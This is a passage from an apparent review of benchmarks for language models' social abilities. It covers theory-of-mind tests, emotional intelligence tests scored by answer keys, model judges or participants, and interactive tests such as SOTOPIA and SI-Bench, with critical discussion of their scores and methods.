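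A second way to make the stories harder is to nest beliefs. "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" is a first-order belief, and "Ben thinks that Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer" is second-order. Hi-ToM includes beliefs up to the fourth order and characters who deceive each other. *ZenGen* (2026), a report on measuring and training social ability in language models, shows how performance falls with depth. Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, answered 89% of first-order questions correctly, 73% of second-order, 65% of third-order and 59% of fourth-order. Fourth-order questions would be hard for most people too, so this decline isn't necessarily specific to machines.

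A model can also be right about what one person believes but wrong about what that person thinks someone else believes. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) give an example in *OmniToM*. Alice puts a ball in a box, then moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but fail to infer that Bob thinks Alice also believes the ball is there. Their test therefore requires a model to list all the relevant beliefs of every character in each of 895 stories.

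When models had to list the relevant beliefs themselves, the best one scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and extra ones. When they only had to classify beliefs from a ready-made list, for example as private or shared, accuracy reached 86%. The gap suggests that identifying relevant beliefs may be harder for models than classifying them, but the score of 61.6 is hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, after the researchers had checked candidate models against 21 human-annotated stories. Careful readers might also disagree about which beliefs are relevant, so a score of 100 may not be attainable.

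### Knowing what someone thinks and predicting what they will do

In the earlier example, a shopper carries a can of mouldy crisps to the till. Tests usually ask whether she knows about the mould, but they could also ask whether she will pay or complain, and whether paying would be reasonable. All the answers follow from the fact that she can't see inside the can. A model may state this fact correctly and still fail to apply it, and a test called SimpleToM examines this difference. Applying the fact is usually what matters in everyday use, as when someone asks a chatbot how their sister will react to some news and wants a prediction of her behaviour.

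Recent results suggest that AI models still have difficulty going from stating a character's belief to using it to predict what the character will do. *ZenGen* introduces SoMBench, a Chinese-language test of 71 social skills with 3,481 questions. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 72.1% overall but only 47.8% on questions that require reasoning from a character's beliefs and desires to an action. GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% overall and 52.2% on those questions, which was the highest score on that skill. These gaps of 24 and 17 points are rough, because the test has an average of about 49 questions per skill, and a chance error of 7 points is normal with that few. The gaps also compare one skill with the whole test, so they don't isolate the step from stating a belief to using it on the same story.

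Games offer a more direct measure because players have to act on their beliefs about an opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play 150 rounds of an "inspection game". The player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's past choices and anticipates how the employee will respond, so doing well requires some idea of what the employer expects.

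GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round when it chose a move directly. It earned 27.8 when it first had to predict the employer's move and the prediction then determined its own. That put it level with the 67 human players. GPT-5 was also level with them, earning 26.6 without such prompting. GPT-4.1 could apparently predict the employer's move but didn't use that ability until the procedure required it.

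The same procedure also raised the scores of two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 points to 22.4 and DeepSeek from 18.0 to 25.1. But Gemini's predictions were worse than chance and DeepSeek's were no better than chance, so these gains cannot have come from predicting the opponent accurately. Players who changed their move more often tended to earn more, so the procedure may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

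Sohail and colleagues' second game was a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication. They found that GPT-5 adapted to its opponents better than people did, but people had three seconds to choose each move and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the models received a written record of them. The result shows that GPT-5 can use what it infers about an opponent, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 does so better than a person who can take notes and has plenty of time.

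### Where current models stand

| Test | People | Recent models | What the scores can still show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Sally-Anne stories (a hidden object moves) | Not tested alongside | 100% for GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 (de Haan and colleagues) | Saturated |
| ToMBench (eight kinds of task) | 85.4% (*ToMBench*) | 84.6% for GPT-5.5 (*ZenGen*) | Little: about level with people, and many parts are near the ceiling |
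| FANToM, as multiple choice | No score on this version | 86.7% for GPT-5.5 (*ZenGen*) | Little: small models come close to the best |
| FANToM, as scored by Yi and colleagues | 87.5% | 40.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A large gap between people and an older model |
| Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | No score | 77.9% for GPT-5.5 (*ZenGen*) | Differences between models |
| SoMBench (71 social skills) | No score | 72.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 (*ZenGen*) | Differences between models |

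The first row comes from de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They also used the Strange Stories, which involve lies, jokes, white lies, sarcasm and the like, and GPT-5 answered and explained every one correctly. Simple written stories no longer distinguish the best models from one another or from people.

ToMBench gives the clearest view of progress over time. GPT-4 scored 75.3% in the original paper, OpenAI's o3 scored 81.8% in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026), and GPT-5.5 has now reached 84.6%. GPT-5.5 made over a third fewer errors than GPT-4, which is slow progress compared with that on FrontierMath Tier 4. But people agree with ToMBench's answer key only about 85% of the time, so GPT-5.5 may have little room left to improve, and the comparison is very weak evidence of which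 skill is advancing faster.

FANToM's two rows look contradictory. On the multiple-choice version in *ZenGen*, even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scores 79.6%, nearly twice what the far stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored in the tests by Yi and colleagues. The two teams prepared and scored the questions differently, which evidently affected the results more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.5's 86.7% and the human 87.5% therefore don't show that the model does as well as people.

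SoMBench leaves models the most room for improvement, partly by design. About half of its questions are harder rewrites of other questions, and it favoured rewrites that models got wrong. Reviewers with a background in psychology checked that each question had a clear answer, so people would probably do well, but only a human baseline could show whether 72% is below an ordinary adult's score.

### Are the models only recognising a familiar kind of test?

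The main objection to all these results is that models have been trained on so many theory-of-mind puzzles that they have learned what kind of answer each one requires. Good evidence supports a version of this objection.

One sign of bias is a large difference between a model's scores on stories with and without a false belief. De Haan and colleagues reproduce earlier results on a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but 36% of the true-belief ones. A test-taker who assumed that every character was mistaken would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones, so not all models share o1-preview's bias. Averaging the two scores would have hidden the bias in both models.

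Newer models may have seen Ullman's altered stories in training, so De Haan and colleagues also wrote new ones based on the same principles. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini solved most of them, including those with a false label or a friend's warning. None of the models fully solved the two kinds in which the object is in plain view. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase, and Adu comes back. He should see the flower at once, but Claude concluded that he would look on the chest. Claude described the story in its written reasoning as a classic false-belief task.

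De Haan and colleagues don't think this is mere pattern-matching. They argue that the change is trivial only to someone who can picture the room, and that a system without mental imagery has to work it out in several steps. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that struggles to work out the scene is more likely to fall back on a familiar plot. The researchers didn't test people on the new stories, though, and some readers might also say that Adu would head for the chest before noticing the flower.

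The form of the question also makes a large difference to scores. SoMBench includes several questions about each scenario. Models averaged 94.5% when they had to pick the one right option, but 55.6% when they had to pick every option that applied. Some of that drop occurs because there are more ways to get a multiple-answer question wrong. Even so, a researcher who used only the single-choice questions would have concluded that the test was nearly solved.

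Training on practice questions provides another check. *ZenGen* trained several models on new stories, some of which imitate the format of existing tests. After the first stage, the smallest model had gained 13 points on Hi-ToM and lost 2 on SoMBench, as one would expect if it had mainly learned the style of the older tests. A larger model gained 6 points on Hi-ToM and 4 on SoMBench, which looks more like a general improvement. Hi-ToM is in English and SoMBench is in Chinese, so language may explain part of the difference.

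Other findings count against the objection. Memory of particular stories can't explain success on newly written ones. Familiar formats can also lower scores. Gong and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 did much better on Hi-ToM without the multiple-choice options, because with them it tended to look for the option that seemed to fit instead of working out the answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) provides some evidence from inside the models. It used stories designed to remove the usual giveaways and traced the mechanism that keeps what a character believes separate from what is true. A system that only matched plots to answers wouldn't need this mechanism.

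Current models probably track beliefs in many stories, but they answer according to the usual plot when a story closely resembles it, so it is more useful to measure consistency than the average score. FANToM's strict scoring rule gives credit for a conversation only if the model answers every question about it correctly, so a lucky guess or a stock answer earns nothing. In the results de Haan and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o scored 11% under this rule, DeepSeek R1 38% and o1-preview 44%. People also score lower under it, as Yi and colleagues note, but a model that understands who knows what should lose far less than these did.

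## Tests of emotional intelligence

The correct answer to a false-belief story can be worked out from what each character saw, but questions about emotion are harder to mark. If a colleague starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, several responses are defensible, and someone has to decide which is best. On tests written for people, psychologists choose the best answer in advance. Newer tests leave the choice to another language model or to the person who was in the conversation. Models easily outscore people on tests with answer keys written by psychologists, but several strong models do no better than guessing when they have to predict which reply a particular person preferred.

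### Multiple-choice tests written for people

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in separate conversations, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

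Each question describes a situation and offers a list of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The answer is relief. The five tests cover the understanding and managing branches of emotional intelligence:

| Test | What the test-taker does | Questions | Human comparison group |
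|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Chooses the emotion that a situation would cause | 42 | 200 Australian undergraduates |
| GEMOK-Blends | Names the two emotions in a longer story | 20 | 180 online workers |
| STEM | Chooses the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 44 | 112 Australian undergraduates |
| GECo Regulation | Chooses two thoughts to have after a setback at work | 28 | Students and university staff |
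| GECo Management | Chooses how to respond to another person's emotion at work | 20 | Students and university staff |

The human score of 56% comes from the studies that first validated these tests, the oldest of which was published in 2008. Most participants were students in their early twenties. The models therefore scored 25 points higher than young, educated volunteers, which is weak evidence of how they would compare with counsellors or with adults in general.

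GECo Regulation is the hardest of the five tests to interpret. In one question, you have just completed an important project, and you are irritated because your boss complains that you neglected your other work. You choose which two of four thoughts you would have. The two healthy thoughts, accepting that bosses are never fully satisfied and remembering the client's praise, earn half a point each. The other options are blaming yourself for being disorganised and concluding that your boss is always unfair. Random choices would therefore score 50% on average, compared with 20% to 25% on the other tests.

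A person who answers that question honestly may admit to stewing about the boss and lose marks. A model has no irritation to manage and can pick the thoughts that psychologists recommend. Its score shows that it knows what would help, and that knowledge is useful for giving advice. A person's score partly reflects how they actually react.

Knowledge of psychology may give models another advantage. The STEU's answer key comes from appraisal theory, which explains each emotion by how a person judges their situation. The key for GECo Management comes from a theory that describes five styles of handling conflict, such as compromise and avoidance, and each is the right answer to four of the 20 questions. The models' training data probably included a good deal about both theories, and most undergraduates haven't studied either.

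The training data may also have included the questions, since the full lists for three of the tests are online. The second half of the study provides some evidence against simple memorisation. After showing ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the questions it had missed, Schlegel and colleagues had it write new questions and answers for each test. People who compared the new scenarios with the originals found no close match for 88% of the new ones. 467 adults each took one of the original tests and ChatGPT's version of it, without knowing that a machine had written any of the questions. The two versions were about equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.46.

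A system that had only memorised the old questions could hardly have written usable new ones. Still, a correlation of 0.46 is modest for two tests that should measure the same thing. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the research team's summary for a wider audience, describes the two versions as equally clear and realistic. The paper reports that the ratings for clarity and realism failed its test of statistical equivalence, although the differences were small. Having the other five models answer the new questions would check for memorisation more directly.

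A perfect score on a multiple-choice test would not show most of the skills a conversation requires. In one GECo Management question, a crying colleague has just lost his job and has to hand his projects over to you. You can listen until he calms down, at the risk of being late for your meeting, or tell him that the meeting is extremely important. Because the question states that he is sad and desperate and lists the possible responses, you don't have to notice his feelings or think of a response. You also don't have to put the response into words or react to what he says next.

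### Role-plays scored by a model judge

Tests of open conversation need a judge to read the replies, and EQ-Bench, a well-known series of emotional intelligence tests, now uses a language model for this. The original version didn't need a judge. Paech (2023) asked models to read a dialogue and predict how strongly a character would feel certain emotions. If a man laughs off having forgotten his sister's birthday, for example, a model might have to rate her hurt, anger and amusement. A program could mark these ratings, and 60 questions were enough for highly repeatable scores. But the scores correlated at 0.97 with those on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, so they may have measured little beyond general ability.

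Version 3 of EQ-Bench, from 2025, tests how models respond to people as well as how they describe them. According to its documentation, it includes role-plays about parenting, relationship conflicts and tension at work, plus some tasks in which the model analyses a transcript. In a role-play, the model must set out what it and the other characters are thinking and feeling before it replies. Afterwards it reviews its own performance.

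According to the *EQ-Bench* summary page on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, the test has 45 scenarios, and most follow a script of messages over three turns. The script makes the test repeatable, but the other character can't respond to what the model has said. Even if the model finds the right words for an angry husband, his next message may be just as angry. Version 4 uses longer conversations with synthetic personas, which are simulated by software and can react to the model. These personas may still be easier to calm than real people.

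The judge in version 3, normally Claude 3.7 Sonnet, can mark each conversation against a list of criteria. This costs about $1.50 for a full run but doesn't separate the best models well. The judge can also compare two models' conversations on the same scenario and decide which is better and by how much. A ranking formula then turns these comparisons into Elo ratings. This method costs $10 to $20 per model.

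The EQ-Bench site lists eight criteria for the comparisons, including empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity and whether the reply suitably supports or challenges the person. The last criterion matters because a model that agreed with everybody would seem kind but wouldn't help someone about to make a mistake. The site also shows how warm, compliant or moralising each model is, but these scores don't affect the rating.

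The documentation's example output includes two models from the French company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3 is rated 1273 (95% interval 1237 to 1308) and Mistral Large 1127 (1092 to 1163), so the judge should prefer Medium about 70% of the time. The intervals don't overlap, so Medium's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But Mistral Medium 3 is also the judge in this example. If it favours its own style, its rating is inflated, and more comparisons would narrow the interval without correcting the rating.

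Rankings judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet have the same limitation. Their intervals reflect how many comparisons the judge made, and would be just as narrow if the judge consistently preferred the wrong kind of reply.

### Recognising emotions and responding to them

Multiple-choice results are hard to compare with role-play results when they come from different models. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models from 2025 on both kinds of task. Its test, FACET, has 480 items in Chinese and English.

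Of the questions, 300 have fixed answers. In one, Mary discovers that her husband secretly deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He brushes off her questions, and she remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily that perhaps she should keep out of the way. The model must choose the emotion behind this remark from a list of 62. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

The other items ask for a reply to somebody who is upset, usually to a single message. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the models' replies in pairs. In English, the results were:

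| Model | Fixed-answer questions | Elo rating for replies | Rank for replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1079 | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 1080 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1089 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1164 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 1150 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 891 | 9 |

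The three models that did best on the fixed-answer questions came sixth, seventh and eighth for their replies. The correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3 in both English and Chinese, but with only nine models, that is indistinguishable from no relation. The results suggest that a model's skill at recognising emotions is a poor predictor of its skill at responding to them, but not that recognising emotions makes it worse at responding.

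GPT-5's replies show how a model's emotional skills can lag behind its other capabilities. In one scenario, a woman has taken the day off to prepare a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband, who had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife, forgets the anniversary and comes home late without a gift. Doubao's reply identified this contrast as what hurt her. GPT-5's reply briefly acknowledged her feelings and then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of optional solutions.

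The content of GPT-5's advice was often good. In English it came second of the nine on emotion regulation, which covers whether the advice fits the situation and whether the person can act on it. It came last on matching the user's tone and on sounding natural. In the DeepMind taxonomy's terms, this looks more like a propensity than a missing ability, and an instruction to write briefly, as a friend would, might have changed its rank considerably. The scoring rules may also have lowered its scores, because they penalised lists and formal structure and let the judge prefer a reply of more than 300 English words only if it was clearly better than its rival.

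Lv and colleagues suspect that training models on human ratings of their answers, as developers often do, encourages formulaic replies. A phrase such as "I understand how you feel" is a safe way to get a good rating. In FACET, models that relied on such phrases tended to get lower marks. The explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

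The fixed-answer scores also need some caution, because a near miss earns nothing and the list of 62 emotions includes anger, annoyance, irritability, resentment and dissatisfaction. No model got more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions right in English, which Lv and colleagues call a universal bottleneck, but people might also do badly under this rule.

Some of the social questions have debatable answers as well. In one, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom behave promiscuously, though you don't know what the couple have agreed. The bride asks whether you've noticed anything unusual. According to the answer key, you should advise her to postpone the wedding if serious doubts persist. Another option, suggesting that she talk to the groom, seems at least as reasonable.

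Models differed most on the highest-stakes questions, in which they read a description of a person in distress and rate the risk of suicide on a five-level scale. In Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level 77% of the time and GLM-4.5 only 34%. Most models tended to overestimate the risk. Several assigned a raised risk to a person who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. Overestimating is probably the safer error, although a list of crisis hotlines may put off someone who only wanted to complain about work.

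### How far to trust a model judge

Lv and colleagues chose their judge by comparing seven models with three psychologists on 75 questions. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. GPT-5 had a slightly higher overall kappa than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.67 versus 0.64), but Gemini was steadier across the criteria.

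Agreement between the judge and the psychologists depended heavily on the question. Kappa was between 0.77 and 0.84 for all seven models on whether a reply matched the user's emotional tone. It was lower on whether the reply sounded natural, between 0.33 and 0.43 for six models and 0.57 for Gemini. Naturalness was also GPT-5's worst criterion in both languages, so its low rank depends partly on the criterion where the judge and the psychologists agreed least.

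Gemini was also one of the nine models it judged. Lv and colleagues removed the models' names from the replies, though a judge might still recognise a familiar style and score it higher. Gemini doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, since it ranked its own replies seventh in English and third in Chinese.

The order in which judges read two replies can also affect their verdict. RP-Bench, a small community project that compares models at role-play, had model judges make 168 comparisons twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judges changed their verdict in 64% of cases. Random verdicts would have changed in about half, so the order of the replies apparently mattered more than their quality. FACET guards against this by comparing each pair in both orders and checking whether the verdicts agree.

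In the same project, 338 people cast 2,013 votes on which model was better at role-play. The correlation between their ranking and the rankings from model judges was between −0.31 and −0.07, depending on how the judges scored. The judges clearly failed to reproduce the human ranking, but people who use chatbots for fiction may vote for whichever model is more fun, which isn't the same as emotional intelligence. The psychologists' ratings in FACET are better evidence on empathy, and they support model judges much more on some criteria than on others.

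Human readers can judge the answers instead. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, an early model, answered patients' medical questions from an online forum, and raters scored its answers higher than physicians' for both quality and empathy. However, raters can tell whether an answer sounds kind, but not whether it comforted the patient who asked or how that patient would feel on learning that a machine wrote it.

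### Conversations scored by the people in them

Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench*, an announcement from one of the organisations behind a 2026 test, argues that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what kind of response they wanted. The test is based on 200 real conversations between people and chatbots. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, describe how they collected them. Each participant received a random topic from a list of 50, such as money, friends or politics, and discussed it with one of eight models without knowing which. The conversation had to include at least five exchanges. The participant then went back over it, one turn at a time:

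1. They marked any change in their mood, choosing from 20 emotions and giving each an intensity from 1 to 7.
2. They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's reply, once for what it had done and once for what they would have preferred.
3. The chatbot used these preferences to write a second reply, and the participant wrote an ideal reply of their own.
4. They compared the three replies in pairs and chose the one they preferred each time.

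Eleven models then read the conversations turn by turn and tried to predict the participants' answers. The models never talked to the participants, so AttuneBench mainly measures how well a model can interpret someone else's conversation.

Suppose a participant mentions that she has lent her brother money again. One chatbot reply advises her to set firmer limits, and another asks how she feels about the loan. Her own version of the reply acknowledges that it's hard to say no to family. If she ranks her own version first, the question second and the advice third, a model has to predict that ranking.

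Lubrano and colleagues scored the predictions with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Three replies form three pairs, so a model scores 1 if it orders all three pairs correctly, 0.33 for two, −0.33 for one, and −1 for none. Random guessing scores 0 on average.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average of 0.34, followed by Opus 4.6 with 0.30. Five of the 11 models had negative averages, which means that they tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. This tendency was clearer for GPT-5.4 (−0.14), Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.13) and Grok 4 (−0.13). Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.03) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.02) were so close to zero that their rankings are better described as no better than guessing.

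One possible reason is that a participant had written one of the three replies. People may favour their own words, and a model biased towards the polished style of other models would tend to rank the participant's reply last. If so, a negative score partly reflects that bias, which would still be a weakness in a model that is supposed to predict what people want to hear.

Success at one of these tasks didn't carry over to the others. Opus 4.7 was the best at ranking replies but the worst at predicting the yes-or-no answers about what participants would have preferred, with 76.7% correct, compared with 82.7% for Mistral Large, the best model on that task. Overall scores ranged only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100 because strengths on some tasks offset weaknesses on others. Lubrano and colleagues describe ranking replies and answering the yes-or-no questions as inversely related, but the correlation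 across conversations was only −0.10, so it is safer to call them unrelated.

Predicting the participants' moods was difficult for every model. Ten of the 11 scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right emotions. Giving the models a participant's starting mood and personality profile didn't improve overall results for most. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored essentially zero on identifying what had felt wrong in conversations that participants rated poorly. Both models are otherwise capable, so they may have scored this low because their answers didn't match the expected format.

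AttuneBench provides another check on model judges. Each model also drafted a reply at every turn, and Mistral Large, one of the 11 models tested, judged the drafts. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.25 or less) with the measures based on participants' answers. Some mismatch is natural because writing a reply and predicting preferences are different tasks. But when Mistral Large, Qwen and Grok wrote out their reasoning, the judge scored their drafts higher, while their predictions of participants' preferences did not improve.

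In AttuneBench, average accuracy on what the chatbot had done also fell slightly during a conversation, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. Accuracy fell in nine of the 11 models. The Schlegel team's summary, by contrast, suggests that language models, unlike tired or moody people, can perform at their best in every interaction.

The main weakness of AttuneBench is that all 200 conversations came from just 11 people, all native English speakers in the United States. Models were much worse at following the moods of participants with a mental health diagnosis, averaging 0.20 on a measure that gives partial credit for similar emotions, compared with 0.31 for the other participants. This would matter because Lubrano and colleagues cite a survey in which about 13% of American adolescents and young adults had used language models for mental health advice. But the comparison is between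 five people and six, so one or two unusually hard-to-read participants could account for much of the difference.

The test also allows only a rough comparison between models and people. In a pilot, three human readers tried to predict the participants' answers in seven of the conversations. They picked the preferred reply in 50% to 72% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%, while the best model averaged 67% on the same conversations. Predicting what a stranger wants to hear is apparently hard for people too, but seven conversations are too few to show whether people and models differ in this skill.

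AttuneBench allows a small comparison between successive models. Opus 4.7 picked the preferred reply in 64.6% of pairs and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in 63.7%, a difference well within what chance could produce. On the yes-or-no questions about what participants would have preferred, Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, at 76.7% against 77.4%. OpenAI's models changed more, since GPT-5.4 tended to rank the replies in the reverse of participants' order and GPT-5.5 did not.

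## Tests of conversation, negotiation and persuasion

The models in AttuneBench predicted what people wanted to hear without talking to them. A test of conduct puts the model in the exchange, with a goal, such as a lower price or a shared plan, and a partner who reacts to each move and often wants something else. A model that is asked which opening offer a seller would find insulting answers once and is marked, but if it has to buy the seller's chair, an insulting first offer affects the rest of the negotiation.

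The partner also makes the results harder to interpret, because a bad score may be partly the other side's fault.

### One SOTOPIA scenario

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a role-play environment in which two players, each a model or a person, pursue private goals. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls SOTOPIA the most authoritative benchmark in the field and lists three earlier studies that relied on it alone.

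In one scenario, both players know that one of them is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other is a passer-by who is interested in it. The buyer's private goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so they can't both succeed completely. Each player also receives a character with an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Players see nothing of each other's profile if their characters are strangers, and everything except the secret if they are friends.

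The players take turns. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, carry out a physical action described in text, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns, and a judge then scores each player on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What it could mean for the buyer of the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How close the price came to $80 |
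| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the buyer behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether the buyer learned anything new and important |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether the buyer gave away the character's secret |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the two parted on better or worse terms |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether the buyer was rude or broke the law |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Whether the buyer came out ahead financially |

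The overall score is the average of the seven scores, so a point for learning something counts as much as a point for getting the chair cheaply. Goal completion is easier to interpret, and GPT-4 also judges it most reliably. When models played, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.22 for keeping secrets. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's ratings to train social agents. A model trained this way may learn what GPT-4 rewards, so GPT-4 is a poor judge of whether the model's social skill has improved.

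Among the 2023 models, GPT-4 averaged 7.62 for goal completion, compared with 6.45 for GPT-3.5 and 5.38 for Llama 2. Llama 2 had matched or beaten GPT-3.5 on several written language tests, so those tests poorly predicted its performance in conversation. A model's success also depended on its partner. In one episode, two players had to find out whether they had a friend in common, and GPT-4 failed because Llama 2 repeatedly failed to answer its questions.

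Zhou and colleagues then compared GPT-4 with people on 20 difficult tasks. GPT-4 scored 4.85 for goal completion when it played with people. People scored 5.95 when they played with GPT-4 and 6.15 when they played with each other. But the researchers had picked these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4, which favored people. The comparison shows that GPT-4 had weaknesses that people didn't share, but not that people would have scored higher on the full set.

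The transcripts show some of those weaknesses. With a target price of $454, GPT-4 sometimes opened by offering exactly $454, so haggling could only raise the price above the target. A person with the same task opened at $400. When two players had to agree on music, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise early, while people held out for what they wanted. GPT-4 also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept restating the other player's points before answering.

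### Understanding a message and answering it

GPT-4 wrote SOTOPIA's characters and scenarios, and real conversations are messier. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) uses 2,221 real dialogues from a Chinese social networking app. Each dialogue stops at a message that is awkward to answer. For example, the other person may have turned down an invitation, suddenly gone cold after days of eager messages, or hinted at something without saying it. The model writes the user's next message, but nobody replies, so the test covers only one turn of the conversation.

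Eight models wrote two replies to each message in a sample of 312 dialogues, one directly and one after a five-part analysis. The analysis covered the other person's motivation, the reason behind it, their emotional attitude, what the user should aim for and how to go about it. Three graduate students scored the analyses and replies 0, 5 or 10. Another graduate student, with a background in psychology, served as the human expert and did the same tasks as the models.

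In the table, the first two columns of scores are averages over the parts of the analysis:

| | Reading the other person | Choosing an aim and approach | Direct reply | Reply after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.4 | 7.6 | 5.94 | 5.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 5.28 | 5.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 | 7.6 | 5.37 | 5.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 7.3 | 4.61 | 4.56 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.47 | 5.06 |
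| GPT-4o | 6.3 | 7.0 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 5.8 | 7.5 | 4.47 | 4.85 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 3.3 | 6.4 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Human expert | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.40 | 6.13 |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost its lead over the expert as the task moved from understanding to acting. It scored 2.3 points higher than the expert at reading the other person and 0.2 higher at deciding what to do, but 0.5 lower at writing the reply. Doubao 1.5 Pro Character was by far the worst at reading people, yet its direct replies scored higher than those of three models that read people much better.

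The scores for both analyses and replies depend on the marking scheme. An analysis earned 10 only if it was deep as well as correct, and the models wrote longer and more detailed analyses than the expert did. A person who sees at once that a message is a brush-off may not write a paragraph about it. A reply earned 10 only if the writer took the lead in the conversation and showed some charm, while a safe and pleasant answer got 5. That standard may suit an app for meeting people, but it would undervalue a plain, kind reply in most other settings. With only one expert, it is unclear whether 6.40 is typical of people or even of psychology graduates.

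The graduate students compared each model's two replies without knowing which was which. For all eight models, they chose the reply written after the analysis less than half the time, with rates from 31% to 49%. Yet for three of the models (GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 Max and Claude Opus 4), the replies written after the analysis had the higher average mark. The two results can differ because there were only three possible marks, and the students had to choose a winner even when both replies got the same one. A model could lose many close comparisons and still gain on average from a few much better replies.

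The score for the human expert's replies also fell, from 6.40 to 6.13. Huang and colleagues suggest that the prescribed analysis interfered with the expert's intuition. The experiment therefore tests one five-part exercise, and its result may not apply to a reasoning model that doesn't have to follow a prescribed analysis.

### A weakness in communication

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of social abilities. Its 137 items, set in Chinese contexts, cover 11 areas, from social perception to moral judgement. Each item describes a situation and gives three possible responses to rank from best to worst. Only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would score about 17%. The format is closer to the written tests of emotional intelligence than to a conversation, but some items are about how to conduct one.

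Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus) averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 Chinese adults with at least an undergraduate education. But in communication, the models averaged 42.8% and the people 51.8%. Communication was the hardest of the 11 areas for both groups, and the only one in which people had a statistically clear lead.

The two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored lowest on communication, at 38.9% and 36.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 came last overall but scored highest on communication, at 50.0%. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that communication is a fairly independent skill.

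One item concerns a first meeting, and one of the possible responses is to bow at 180 degrees, which would mean bending completely double. Ten of the 14 people ranked it last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked it second in all three of their attempts, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness.

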